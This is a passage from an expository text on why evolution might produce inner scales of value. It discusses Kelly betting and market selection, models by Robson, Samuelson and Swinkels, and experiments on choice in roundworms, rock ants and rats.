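A zero-intelligence trader that does badly in one period starts the next on equal terms with the others. Selection begins when traders carry their wealth forward, because those who do well can then make larger trades. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much a gambler should stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose an investor can make an even-money bet again and again, with a 60% chance of winning, and stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows on average by

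$$g(f) = 0.6\,\ln(1+f) + 0.4\,\ln(1-f)$$

per round. This is highest at *f* = 0.2, where the effect of staking slightly more, 0.6/(1 + *f*) − 0.4/(1 − *f*), is zero.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected gain per round | Log growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | 450 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | 749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | 78 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.034 | 3 |
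| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | 0 |

The investor's expected gain rises with her stake, but above 20% her wealth typically grows more slowly, and at 50% it shrinks towards nothing. The high averages come from rare runs of luck. An investor who maximises expected wealth will stake everything each time and lose it all the first time a bet fails.

An investor can ruin himself this way while choosing consistently. If his utility is his wealth raised to the power 0.63, he maximises expected utility by staking half. He has a complete and transitive ranking and knows the true odds, yet he almost certainly goes broke. An investor with the same tastes who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is just under 54% will stake 20%, the best stake for growth. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved more generally that rational investment rules can die out and that surviving rules need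 not be rational. In their model, if all investors save the same share of their wealth, the market favours the rule with the highest log growth. That rule can be a habit of staking a fifth, which doesn't require comparing any options.

### Do accurate beliefs win?

In most markets the odds depend on what other traders think. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, Ana and Ben spend all their money on tickets that pay out on heads and tickets that pay out on tails. Ana correctly believes the chance of heads is 60%, and Ben believes it is 50%. Each follows the Kelly rule for this market, which is to divide the money in proportion to the chances they believe in. Each head multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they start with equal wealth, after 60 heads and 40 tails Ana has about seven and a half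 times as much as Ben.

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders who also choose how much to save. It assumes that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every event they might disagree about, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Attitudes to risk then have no effect on who survives. In a case like the coin, survival depends on

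$$\ln \beta_i - \sum_s p_s \ln \frac{p_s}{p_{i,s}}$$

where *β*ᵢ is trader *i*'s patience (the weight given to the next round relative to this one), *p*ₛ is the true probability of outcome *s*, and *p*ᵢ,ₛ is the probability that the trader assigns to it. The sum measures how inaccurate the trader's beliefs are. A trader with a lower total than someone else's eventually consumes almost nothing. The sum is zero for Ana and 0.020 for Ben, so Ben loses out if they are equally patient. If his *β* is more than about 2% higher than hers, Ana loses out, although she is right about the coin.

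Blume and Easley also showed that traders with accurate beliefs may not end up richer than others when markets are incomplete. Suppose Ana and Ben can invest only in shares of the same farm, and nobody offers bets on the harvest. Ben is too optimistic about harvests, so he saves more. He consumes 5% of his wealth each year, while Ana, whose forecasts are accurate, consumes 10%. They earn the same return on the rest, so if they start out equal, Ben will be about fifteen times as rich after fifty years. In a complete market, Ana could profit from his mistake by selling him claims on good harvests at high prices.

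### Testing the traders one at a time

Prices can become more accurate even if no trader's beliefs do. In the coin market, the price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads is the average of Ana's and Ben's beliefs, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 0.55 and reaches about 0.59 after 60 heads and 40 tails. A statistician who began by considering a 60% coin and a 50% coin equally likely, and updated by Bayes' rule, would give the same forecasts. Ana's and Ben's beliefs have stayed the same, and only their shares of the wealth have changed.

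An experimenter would have to test a market's members individually, outside the market, to find out how much of its order comes from them. One of Becker's buyers, tested at many different prices, would soon violate GARP. A zero-intelligence trader would refuse losing trades but show no preference among profitable ones. Ana would keep betting as if heads had a 60% chance, even on a coin for which Ben's belief was correct.

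Someone who has grown rich by staking 20% of her wealth on each even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning could be following a habit or calculating each stake. Offering her bets with a 55% chance would show which. If she calculates the stake that makes her wealth grow fastest, she will reduce it to 10%. If she is following a habit, she will keep staking 20%, and her wealth will stop growing.

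## Why would selection build an inner ranking at all?

A fixed habit can work as well as calculation while conditions stay the same, and it takes less effort, so we need to explain why an animal would evolve an internal scale of value.

### Local information

The economist Arthur Robson bases his explanation on the difference between what an animal can inherit and what it has to find out for itself. An animal inherits dispositions that served its ancestors over many generations, but it doesn't inherit information about where the berries are this week. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm, who sees long-run results, and the individual to the manager, who is the only one who knows what is happening today.

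Robson and Robalino's model concerns foods and the places to look for them. For example, an animal might need both berries and nuts, and its number of offspring might depend on whichever it collects fewer of. It forages for six hours a day. The best spot for berries yields 6 an hour, and the best spot for nuts yields 3. Its best split is two hours on berries and four on nuts, which yields 12 of each. If these yields lasted for thousands of generations, selection could fix the whole routine, including the route, and the animal would have nothing to decide.

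But yields may change from year to year. If berries fall to 3 an hour and nuts rise to 6, the old routine brings in 6 berries and 24 nuts, and the animal does half as well as one that spends four hours on berries. Selection is too slow to produce the right routine for a single year. But the benefit of a balanced diet has stayed the same for generations, and one animal could hardly discover it in a lifetime. Robson and Robalino conclude that the best design gives the animal a utility function that matches the effect of its diet on reproduction. The animal then uses what it knows about this year's yields to get as much utility as it can.

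The argument therefore applies only in environments where the value of outcomes is stable for many generations while the best way to reach them changes quickly. Even there, other designs may work. An animal that always gathers whichever food it has less of also ends the day with 12 of each in both years. It compares two amounts of food without evaluating a diet or a plan.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, consider a more extreme alternative, in which a utility function assigns 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to everything else. The animal would then be an automaton with a list of instructions, and it would choose just as well. They think an animal that draws inferences is probably more efficient than one with such an immense list, but they call this argument speculative.

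### Why not want offspring and nothing else?

Robson and Robalino argue that an animal that valued only offspring, and treated food as a means to that end, would have too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A produces two offspring two-thirds of the time and one otherwise, while option B produces two only a third of the time. An animal with no inherited preference tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and picks at random if they tie. It settles on B a third of the time. Even ten trials of each option would leave about a 6% chance of error. An animal born with a preference for A always takes it and averages 1.67 offspring, against 1.56 for the animal that learns by trying each once. If the two types start in equal numbers, the type born preferring A will be about twice as common as the other after ten generations.

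Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, attribute the same fact to individuals' mistakes about cause and effect. Someone who fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants. But selection can adjust the strength of a sexual urge much more easily than it can produce people born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth.

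In their model, an animal can eat something or leave it. It survives with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't, and it has an imperfect estimate of each. It values survival at 1 and the act of eating at *y*, so it eats if its estimate of *p*, plus *y*, is higher than its estimate of *q*. Selection favours the value of *y* for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p-q \mid \hat p-\hat q=-y\,]=0$$

where the hats mark the animal's estimates. In other words, whenever the animal is undecided, eating and not eating should on average be equally good for its survival. If it interprets its information correctly, the best *y* is zero.

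In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. *q* is always one-third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. If the animal cares only about survival, it survives 50% of the time, the same as if it ate everything it found. The best value of *y* is one-third, which raises its survival to 52.5%. An animal that knew *q* would reach 55.6%.

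The strength of a desire can therefore reflect how bad the animal's judgement is, as well as how valuable the food is. Suppose that when an animal judges two actions equally safe, the first is in fact safer by 10 percentage points, and that each extra point of difference in its judgement corresponds to half a point in reality. The best bonus for the first action is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If each judged point corresponds to only a twentieth of a point in reality, the best bonus is 2. This outweighs any possible difference in survival, so the animal always takes the first action. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is close to this case, because people rarely have good information that they should stop. When an animal's own information is nearly worthless, the utility that selection favours has the same effect as a fixed rule.

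Selection may also favour desires that don't fit a simple ranking of foods. Suppose eating a steak is worth 2 to someone, and seeing one without eating it is worth −1. Eating a steak in front of her is then worth 3 more than refusing it, but eating one she has to hunt for is worth only 2 more than staying at home. If she thinks either would expose her to a danger worth −2.5, she eats the steak in front of her but doesn't go hunting. These choices fit a ranking only if having no steak counts as a different option when a steak is in front of her. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that wanting food more when it is in view can be useful. People may have good information about how dangerous today's hunt is but poor information about whether they can safely skip a meal, so their beliefs should influence hunting more than eating.

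### How many rules does a ranking replace?

Selection may also favor an inner scale because it saves storage, as the size of Rayo and Robson's list suggests. A chooser with one score for each option can choose from any set of options. Without scores, it might have a rule for each pair, or a table like the fruit program's with a row for each possible set.

| Options | Scores | Rules for pairs | Rows for selections of two or more |
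|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | about 16.8 million |

A chooser with three options needs three pairwise rules or three scores, but with 24 options it needs 276 rules or only 24 scores. Scores are also easier to update. If one of the 24 foods becomes less nourishing, a chooser with scores has to change one number. A chooser with pairwise rules has to reconsider 23 rules, and may end up with cyclic choices if it changes only some of them.

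The saving is largest when many options appear in many combinations. An animal that meets only 12 of the 276 pairs can manage with 12 rules, fewer than the 24 scores it would otherwise need. If the heaviest food is always the best, "take the heaviest" covers every choice without any stored scores.

Some theorists make the stronger claim that orderly choice between very different goods is impossible without a common scale. Sripada reports this as the "How else?" argument. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, quotes a version by Shizgal and Conover, whose rats traded off sugar solution against electrical brain stimulation. They wrote that for choice to be orderly, "the utility of all competing resources must be represented on a single, common dimension." The kitchen machine that spends half its budget on rice and half on beans is a counterexample, since it responds to every price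 change in an orderly way without scoring anything. Spurrett claims only that a common scale is a workable solution.

### Are drives enough?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks most animals can do without preferences. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, sets out Sterelny's argument, which begins with belief. A cockroach runs when it feels a gust of air, and this works because enough of those gusts come from predators. Such simple responses fail when other animals exploit them, as when a predator copies the flashes that fireflies use to find mates. Selection may then favour states more like beliefs, which combine several cues and can guide several actions.

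Sterelny argues that motivation is different because its signals come from inside the body. The parts of an animal survive or die together, so selection should favor reliable signals between them, such as thirst, over deceptive ones. When two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can settle which one the animal acts on. He therefore doubts that an animal would gain much by acting on preferences about drinks instead of on thirst. He accepts that preferences help when an animal can do many different things or develops new needs, but he thinks even humans have only partly switched from drives to preferences.

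His argument works best where each need has a reliable signal and one good response. Spurrett objects that neither is guaranteed. Artificial sweeteners trigger the receptors for sugar, so even a normally reliable signal can mislead. And a cold animal that knows exactly how cold it is may still have to choose between shivering, huddling with others and moving somewhere warmer, which differ in the energy and time they take and the danger they involve.

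A fixed order of priority handles such trade-offs badly. The animal that gathers whichever food it has less of needs only two kinds of hunger to balance its diet. But if a hawk starts to hunt near the nuts, the animal also has to weigh hunger against danger. It will stay away until it starves if safety always comes first, or risk its life for a single nut if food does. An animal that can compare how hungry it is with how great the danger is will accept the risk only when it badly needs nuts.

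Spurrett proposes that preferences exist to make the choice of action more efficient. He defines a preference as a state that approximately represents the expected value of an action, given the condition of the animal and its surroundings. Preferences are useful when the same limbs have several incompatible uses and no simple cue shows which use is best. In a later essay, *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, he imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for every activity. Such an animal could drink and scratch itself at the same time, so it would have less need to rank the two.

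Preferences also have to bring enough benefit to justify the resources needed to build and run them. Spurrett gives the example of sea slugs, which would eat their own eggs if a hormone didn't suppress feeding during laying, so the slug doesn't need to assign eggs a low score. He expects real animals to have a mix of mechanisms, perhaps with a detailed ranking of foods but only a simple threshold for when to stop eating and flee.

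Part of the dispute is about the word "preference". Sterelny means a state that represents a goal and supports planning, whereas Spurrett's definition requires neither. Spurrett suggests that if a drive represents how strongly the animal needs something, it may already be a preference in his sense. The remaining dispute is whether drives compete by degree or by fixed priority. Very hungry animals often accept dangers that well-fed ones avoid, which counts against fixed priority, though Spurrett warns that this doesn't prove that one scale covers everything the animal does.

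He also argues that an animal can't learn from reward without preferences, because its policy ranks the actions available in each situation. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the learner with a separate weight for each pair of options also ranks the two in front of it, without scoring either.

### Selecting preferences through the strategies they cause

Selection can act on preferences only through the behaviour they cause. Economists who study this in games call their method the indirect evolutionary approach. It gives each type a utility function instead of a fixed strategy like those in the example of hawks and doves. Players choose the actions that maximise their own utility, those actions determine how many offspring they have, and the utility functions of players with more offspring spread. The utility function that spreads need not be the number of offspring.

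DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which each of two partners decides how much effort to make. In one version, a player's reproductive payoff is

$$\text{own effort} \times \left(12 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{partner's effort} - \text{own effort}\right)$$

Two selfish players each make an effort of 8 and get a payoff of 64. An altruist adds a third of her partner's payoff to her own when deciding what to do. Two altruists each make an effort of 9 and get a payoff of 67.5.

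| Player | Payoff with a selfish partner | Payoff with an altruistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 64 | 66.9 |
| Altruistic | 64.3 | 67.5 |

The altruist does better with either partner, so altruism spreads. Her partner can see her preferences, expects her to work harder, and works harder in response. If partners couldn't see each other's preferences, this advantage would disappear.

DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that earlier models of this kind left out a simpler type, which always takes the same action. Among altruists, a player who always makes an effort of 9 also gets 67.5, without having any preferences. If working out the best response reduces a player's payoff even slightly, the fixed strategy does better. But once players stop responding to each other, an effort of 9 is no longer best, because an effort of 8.25 gets more against a partner who always makes an effort of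 9. They prove that, with such a reduction, the only stable strategy is the fixed action that two selfish players would choose, which here is an effort of 8.

An environment with several related games can reverse this result. A player with fixed actions may need a different one for each game, while a utility maximiser can use the same degree of altruism in all of them. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised players for each number they had to store and added a fixed penalty for working out the best response. When the storage penalty was large enough, utility maximisers usually took over the population. Players with fixed actions still won if the two games were almost identical or one of them was very rare, because a single action was then good enough for both.

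The result depends heavily on the penalties assigned to storage and computation. In the main simulations, the penalty for storing one number was 100 or 200 times the penalty for working out the best responses, which DiGiovanni and colleagues concede may look unrealistic. The simulations also include no penalty for learning how effort affects payoffs in each game. A utility maximiser needs that knowledge, while a player with an inherited fixed action doesn't, so the comparison may understate the penalty for maximising.

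### Tastes that offset mistakes

Preferences can differ from reproductive or material payoffs even when nobody else can see those preferences. *Preferences as Heuristics* (Mohlin and Rigos, 2024) models people who compare two actions imperfectly and make more mistakes when the payoffs are close. A taste for one action makes people less likely to miss it when it is better, but more likely to choose it when it is worse. The best taste balances these two errors.

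Mohlin and Rigos discuss honesty as one application. In a hypothetical case, telling the truth yields a payoff 1 higher than lying on 80% of occasions, because lies are usually discovered, and 1 lower on the other 20%. If people choose according to the logit formula with *λ* = 1, a taste for truth has the following effects.

| Taste for truth | Lies when truth pays more | Tells the truth when lying pays more | Average gain over always lying |
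|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 0.53 |
| 1.8 | 6% | 69% | 0.62 |
| 5 | less than 1% | 98% | 0.60 |

The best taste for telling the truth is about 1.8. It would be weaker in a society where people rarely discover lies, because telling the truth would be advantageous less often. Mohlin and Rigos suggest this may explain Gächter and Schulz's finding that people have weaker preferences against lying in countries where rule-breaking is common.

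If people never made mistakes, they would do best with no taste at all. The people in this model already compare utilities when they choose, as the animals in Samuelson and Swinkels's model do. Both models can therefore explain why an inner scale would be biased, but not why anyone has one.

Someone with a taste for truth lies more often as the reward for lying grows, whereas someone who follows a fixed rule of honesty is equally honest whatever the reward. With a taste of 1.8, a person tells the truth 69% of the time when a lie would earn 1 more, but only 4% of the time when it would earn 5 more.

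## How do worms and ant colonies choose consistently?

If an inner scale of value is worth having only for animals with many options to weigh, very simple animals are a good place to look for consistent choice without such a scale. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped.

### Prices and budgets for a worm

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave these worms a version of the test that economists give to shoppers. The two goods were bacteria, *Comamonas* and *Bacillus simplex*, and the worms grow faster on *Comamonas*. A tiny chip held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams, one for each food, and left its head free to swing between them. Worms swallow by contracting their throats, and electrodes recorded each contraction,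 or "pump", for 12 minutes.

The experimenters treated pumps as money. Doubling the density of a stream doubles the bacteria a worm gets from each pump, which halves their price. Each pump can be spent in only one stream, so eating more of one food means eating less of the other. Some worms pumped much more than others, so the experimenters set every worm's budget to 1 and recorded the share spent on each food. For example, with *Comamonas* at density 1 and *B. simplex* at density 3, a worm that spends 40% of its pumps on *Comamonas* eats 0.4 units of it and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units of *B. simplex*.

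The experiment used 203 worms and seven combinations of food densities, each corresponding to a budget line. Of the worms, 104 had spent about a day on a plate with patches of both foods. When the streams were equally dense, worms with and without this experience spent most of their pumps on *Comamonas*, and the experienced worms favoured it more strongly. When *Comamonas* was dilute enough, both groups spent most of their pumps on *B. simplex*. Neither group violated GARP, the test of whether purchases fit a single utility function.

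The test was easy to pass, however. Each worm faced only one budget line, so the choices that passed were averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms. Katzen and colleagues calculated that if every average were a random number, the set would still pass 87% of the time. Worms that each chose at random should pass even more often, because their averages would be close to one-half on every line. Becker's random buyers passed on average for the same reason.

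A much stricter test uses 11 budget lines from experiments on people, and random numbers pass it only 6% of the time. Katzen and colleagues used the worms' results to predict their choices on those lines, and the predictions passed in at least 98% of simulations. But no worm has been tested on those lines. The worms' spending on *Comamonas* rose steadily as it became denser relative to the other food, which is better evidence that they weren't choosing at random.

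### How the worms pass

The worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods, so what they ate depended on how long their heads stayed in each stream. A crawling worm swings its head from side to side and bends further towards an attractive smell or taste. Katzen and colleagues propose that sensory neurons shorten bends into the worse stream and extend bends into the better one. This would explain why the share of pumps used on a food rises as each pump yields more of that food relative to the other. They prove that, with two foods, any chooser that follows this pattern will satisfy GARP.

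Suppose *Comamonas* has density 1 and *B. simplex* has density 3 in one test, and the densities are swapped in another. A worm's choices can conflict only if, in each test, it could have eaten what it ate in the other without pumping more. That requires it to use at least 75% of its pumps on *Comamonas* when *Comamonas* is scarce, and at most 25% when it is plentiful. A worm that uses a larger share of its pumps on a food when that food is denser therefore can't make conflicting choices in these tests. The kitchen machine can't either, because it always spends half its budget on each food.

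Katzen and colleagues also fitted the averages with a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

$$U = \big(\beta\, q_H^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_M^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *q*_H and *q*_M are the amounts eaten of *Comamonas* and *B. simplex*, *β* is the weight on *Comamonas*, and *ρ* measures how easily one food can replace the other. The function ranks mixtures of the two foods. But the proposed mechanism at most compares the stream that the worm's head is in with the one it has just left, so it never compares two mixtures. The mixture the worm eats is the result of 12 minutes of head bends between the streams.

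The experimenters looked for a signal of value in the AWC neurons, a pair of sensory cells that respond when food changes from better to worse. Across the seven combinations of densities, the response didn't track the utility of the mixture that worms ate, their preference for *Comamonas*, or any other measure of value that the experimenters tried. It was strongest when the two foods were about equally dense, so that density didn't indicate which was better.

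These cells do carry something close to a value. A day's experience with both foods strengthened their response to a switch from *Comamonas* to *B. simplex*. In worms with a mutation that impairs AWC and one other pair of neurons, the same experience had no detectable effect on food choice, although the worms still preferred *Comamonas*. So the cells probably carry learned information about which food is better, and it affects what the worm eats. But a signal about the difference between two foods doesn't place either of them on a scale with other foods. The worm has 12 pairs of sensory neurons that respond to bacteria, and a value for each food could be spread across several of them. The utility function also ranks mixtures, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the worm does.

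It is also unclear what the worms gain from mixing their foods. They grow at a rate of 0.50 a day on *Comamonas* and 0.43 on *B. simplex*. To grow as fast as possible, a worm should eat only *B. simplex* if that stream is more than about 16% denser, and only *Comamonas* otherwise. But the worms ate from both. Katzen and colleagues suggest that each food may contain nutrients that the other lacks, or that the worms benefit from checking the other stream. Alternatively, a worm may be unable to stop or reverse a bend quickly enough to stay in one stream.

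### A cycle of smells

The same species can also choose in a cycle. For *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish and let them crawl towards either of two substances. They tested every pair of 28 options, which were various doses of seven attractive substances and a plain buffer. In more than 85% of cases, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more when offered alone. But at certain doses, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

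A group of worms could produce such a cycle even if each worm chose consistently, because their tastes could differ. To rule this out, the experimenters retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. They mostly chose diacetyl the second time, so they didn't have a lasting preference for trimethylthiazole.

The cause was interference between smells. A moderate amount of diacetyl in the air of the dish made worms avoid trimethylthiazole, which normally attracts them. Trimethylthiazole in the air did not make them avoid diacetyl. Iwanir and colleagues traced the interference mainly to one pair of sensory neurons, AWA, which respond to both smells. Mutant worms that lacked the diacetyl receptor on these neurons still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was in the air.

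Interference also changed choices among three options. When the options were isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and plain buffer, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. Replacing the buffer with trimethylthiazole reversed this ratio, although only about 10% of worms went to trimethylthiazole.

An observer could remove the cycle by treating "trimethylthiazole in air that contains diacetyl" as a separate option. This description can be tested because the option occurs both when the two smells compete and when diacetyl fills the dish, and it attracted worms poorly in both experiments. But the worm doesn't need to represent such an option, since interference inside one pair of cells is enough to produce the behaviour.

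Full cycles made up only 3% of the 243 sets of three different substances that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence. The concentrations may also be unusual in nature, in which case selection has had little opportunity to remove the interference.

### Leaving sooner

A third experiment suggests how a worm could trade off effort against food without comparing its options. In *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) used an antibiotic to make *Comamonas* cells grow into long filaments. The filaments were as nutritious as normal cells and attracted worms just as strongly, but worms got less food from each pump. The researchers then put worms in a T-shaped maze for an hour, with normal cells in one arm and filaments in the other.

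At equal densities, slightly more worms ended up on the normal bacteria than on the long ones, roughly 55 to 45. They showed no clear preference when the long bacteria were 1.5 times as dense, and preferred the long ones at twice the density. Economists would say that the extra effort reduced the value of the long bacteria to two-thirds that of the normal ones. If so, worms should also be indifferent between normal bacteria at density 2 and long ones at density 3, and between normal ones at 0.5 and long ones at 0.75. Millet and colleagues found no significant preference in either case. This is modest support for the economic model, because a preference as weak as 55 to 45 is easy to miss.

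When filmed alone on a patch of one food, worms left long bacteria sooner than normal bacteria, but they entered patches of either just as quickly. Worms in the maze could therefore end up mostly on the easier food because they stay longer wherever eating is easy, without comparing the two arms.

This rule would produce consistent choices among any number of patches. Suppose a worm stays an average of 10 minutes in patch A, 6 in patch B and 4 in patch C, and each time it leaves a patch, it is equally likely to find any patch on offer. With A and B on offer, it spends 10/16, or 62.5%, of its feeding time in A. With B and C, it spends 60% in B, and with A and C, it spends 71% in A. These figures fit a score model exactly if each patch's score is the logarithm of the average stay there. Yet the worm needn't store any scores, because the length of each stay depends only on what it finds in that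 patch.

The odour cycle arose because a worm's response to one smell depended on another. When the response to each option depends only on that option, as in the patch example, the options have a fixed order. In the chip, the worms did respond to both foods together. But with two foods, a worm always satisfies GARP if the share it spends on a food never falls as that food becomes relatively cheaper. A worm could pass this test with every pair of three foods and still favour the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. So the experiments don't contradict each other, and a GARP test with three foods would be more informative.

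### The ants' threshold rule

Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*) live in small cavities, and a colony whose nest is destroyed has to find a new one. Its scouts prefer dark nests and also consider size and entrance width. Colonies usually move into the best nest available, even when a poor nest is much closer.

Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, proposed that each scout follows a rule that involves no comparison of nests:

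1. She searches until she finds a nest, and judges its quality with some error.
2. If the quality seems to exceed her own fixed threshold, she accepts the nest and starts leading other ants there one at a time.
3. If it doesn't, she leaves and goes on searching, with no need to remember the nest she rejected.

Once enough ants have gathered in a nest, they begin to carry the rest of the colony there.

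Robinson and colleagues found that simulated ants with no memory can appear to compare nests. Biologists had earlier suggested that real scouts compare nests, or that they hesitate longer before leading others to a poor one. In the simulations, 98% of the ants that switched between a good and a poor nest went on to recruit for the good one, compared with 92% of such scouts in real colonies. Most ants that found the poor nest first rejected it and later accepted the good one. The simulated ants also appeared to hesitate over a poor nest when it was the only one available, because they kept leaving and returning until they happened to judge it good enough.

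To test whether ants compare nests, the experimenters put radio tags on 752 ants from six colonies and offered each colony one good nest and two poor ones. If an ant compares nests, she should go back to the good one after seeing it and then a poor one. Only 20 ants could be used to check this. Eleven returned to the good nest and nine went to the other poor one, which is close to what random search would produce. The sample is small, though. Even if such ants return to the good nest 70% of the time, about one experiment in nine would find 11 or fewer out of 20 doing so. Robinson and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a scout's past visits shift her threshold, because a model with this feature gave almost the same results.

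*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (Robinson, Feinerman and Franks, 2014) reports an experiment in which automatic doors prevented individual ants from comparing two nests. Once a tagged ant had entered one nest, the door of the other would no longer open for her. Six colonies each moved once with this restriction and once without it. The three colonies offered nests that were far apart chose the good nest both times. When the nests were close together, colonies often split between them, but no more often with the restriction than without it. The median time to a decision was 38 minutes in both conditions.

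The doors kept few scouts from visiting both nests, since only 13 of 115 active scouts did so when they were free to. But this low number also suggests that colonies rarely depend on scouts that have seen both. Robinson and colleagues also found signs that ants' thresholds are stable. Six of the 11 ants that switched or tried to switch nests in their first move did so again in their second, compared with 5 of the 27 that had not switched before.

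### One hundred thresholds

A simplified colony shows how the rule produces an order. Suppose 100 ants have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and make no errors. A poor nest scores 24, a middling one 50 and a good one 76. All the nests are equally easy to find, and each ant accepts the first one she finds that reaches her threshold. The poor nest is therefore acceptable to 24% of the ants and the good nest to 76%, which match the acceptance rates in Robinson and colleagues' model.

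| Nests available | Ants accepting the good nest | The middling nest | The poor nest | Still searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and middling | 51 | 25 | | 24 |
| Middling and poor | | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Good and poor | 64 | | 12 | 24 |
| All three | 47 | 21 | 8 | 24 |

With the good and poor nests, 24 ants would accept either and split evenly between them, so the result is decided by the 52 ants whose thresholds lie between the two scores and who would accept only the good nest. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, observed the same pattern in another species, *Myrmica kotokui*. They first tested 336 workers one at a time with two sugar solutions, and 307 responded consistently over three trials. Some drank both, some drank neither, and 119 drank only the stronger one. When six colonies were then given both solutions, all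 six preferred the stronger, and only the workers that had earlier drunk just the stronger solution responded to it significantly more often.

Under the threshold rule, the colony chooses whichever of two nests more ants would accept, because ants that would accept both split evenly between them. The number of ants that would accept each nest is fixed, so the colony's choices can't form a cycle, even if the ants disagree about what makes a good nest.

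The colony could be less consistent if every ant instead compared the nests and backed her favourite, because majority choice can be cyclic. Suppose a third of the ants rank three nests X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

The threshold rule also limits the effect of a decoy, an unattractive option that changes the choice between two others. In the table, adding the poor nest to the other two takes four ants from each but leaves the good nest well ahead. In 2009 Edwards and Pratt gave real *Temnothorax* colonies two nests, neither clearly better, and found that adding a less attractive third nest didn't change the colonies' preference. Sasaki and Pratt later gave this kind of choice to both colonies and single ants, and decoys influenced only the single ants. A lone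 ant has to visit all the nests herself, so one nest can affect how she judges another, while most scouts in a colony see only one nest.

The order can change if one nest is much easier to find, because the colony's choices then depend on where the nests are as well as how good they are. If 90% of ants find the nearer nest first, a distant good nest still beats a nearby poor one by 54 ants to 22, but it loses to a nearby middling one by 31 to 45.

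### Is the spread of thresholds an encoded ordering?

No ant in this example ranks the nests, yet the colony's choices fit a ranking. The colony could be said to encode this ranking in its distribution of thresholds, since changing the distribution changes its choices. Without the 52 ants whose thresholds lie between 24 and 76, the colony would split evenly between the poor nest and the good one. The 14 ants with thresholds from 77 to 90 would still make it prefer a nest that scores 90 to the good one.

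However, no change in the thresholds could make the colony prefer the poor nest when both are equally easy to find. Every ant that accepts a score of 24 also accepts a score of 76, so the good nest always has at least as many supporters. The thresholds determine which differences in quality the colony can detect, but how the ants judge quality determines the direction of its preference. If an experimenter could make every scout rate light nests above dark ones, the colony's choices would reverse for every pair of nests that differ only in light. The ants' judgement of quality is therefore a better candidate for an encoded ordering, by the standard of intervention, than the spread of their thresholds.

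This assumes that all the ants use the same scale. They might instead have separate standards for darkness, size and entrance width, and differ in which one they apply most strictly. Radio tags could help test this by recording which nests each ant accepts over many moves. If the ants share a scale, any ant that accepts a given nest should also accept every nest that the colony prefers to it, apart from occasional errors. If some ants reliably accept a dark, cramped nest but reject a light, roomy one, while others do the reverse, they don't share a scale. The colony's ordering would then exist only in the number of ants that accept each nest.

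## Do animals and people consult values when they choose?

When the payoffs for A and C changed places, a frozen copy of the three-weight learner kept choosing A. A chooser that consults the current value of each option would switch immediately. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used this difference to find out what a rat knows when it presses a lever.

### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind whatever they did. They then removed the lever and made one of the foods unpleasant by following it with an injection that causes nausea. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats pressed less if the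 injection had followed the food they had worked for.

The experimenters withheld food in the final test so that the rats couldn't learn from it. If each press had still brought a nasty pellet, even a learner that stores only a tendency to press would soon have stopped. The free food serves as a comparison. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain why one group pressed less.

| What the rat has stored | What the illness does to it | Pressing in the test |
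|---|---|---|
| A tendency to press | Nothing, because the lever was absent | Continues |
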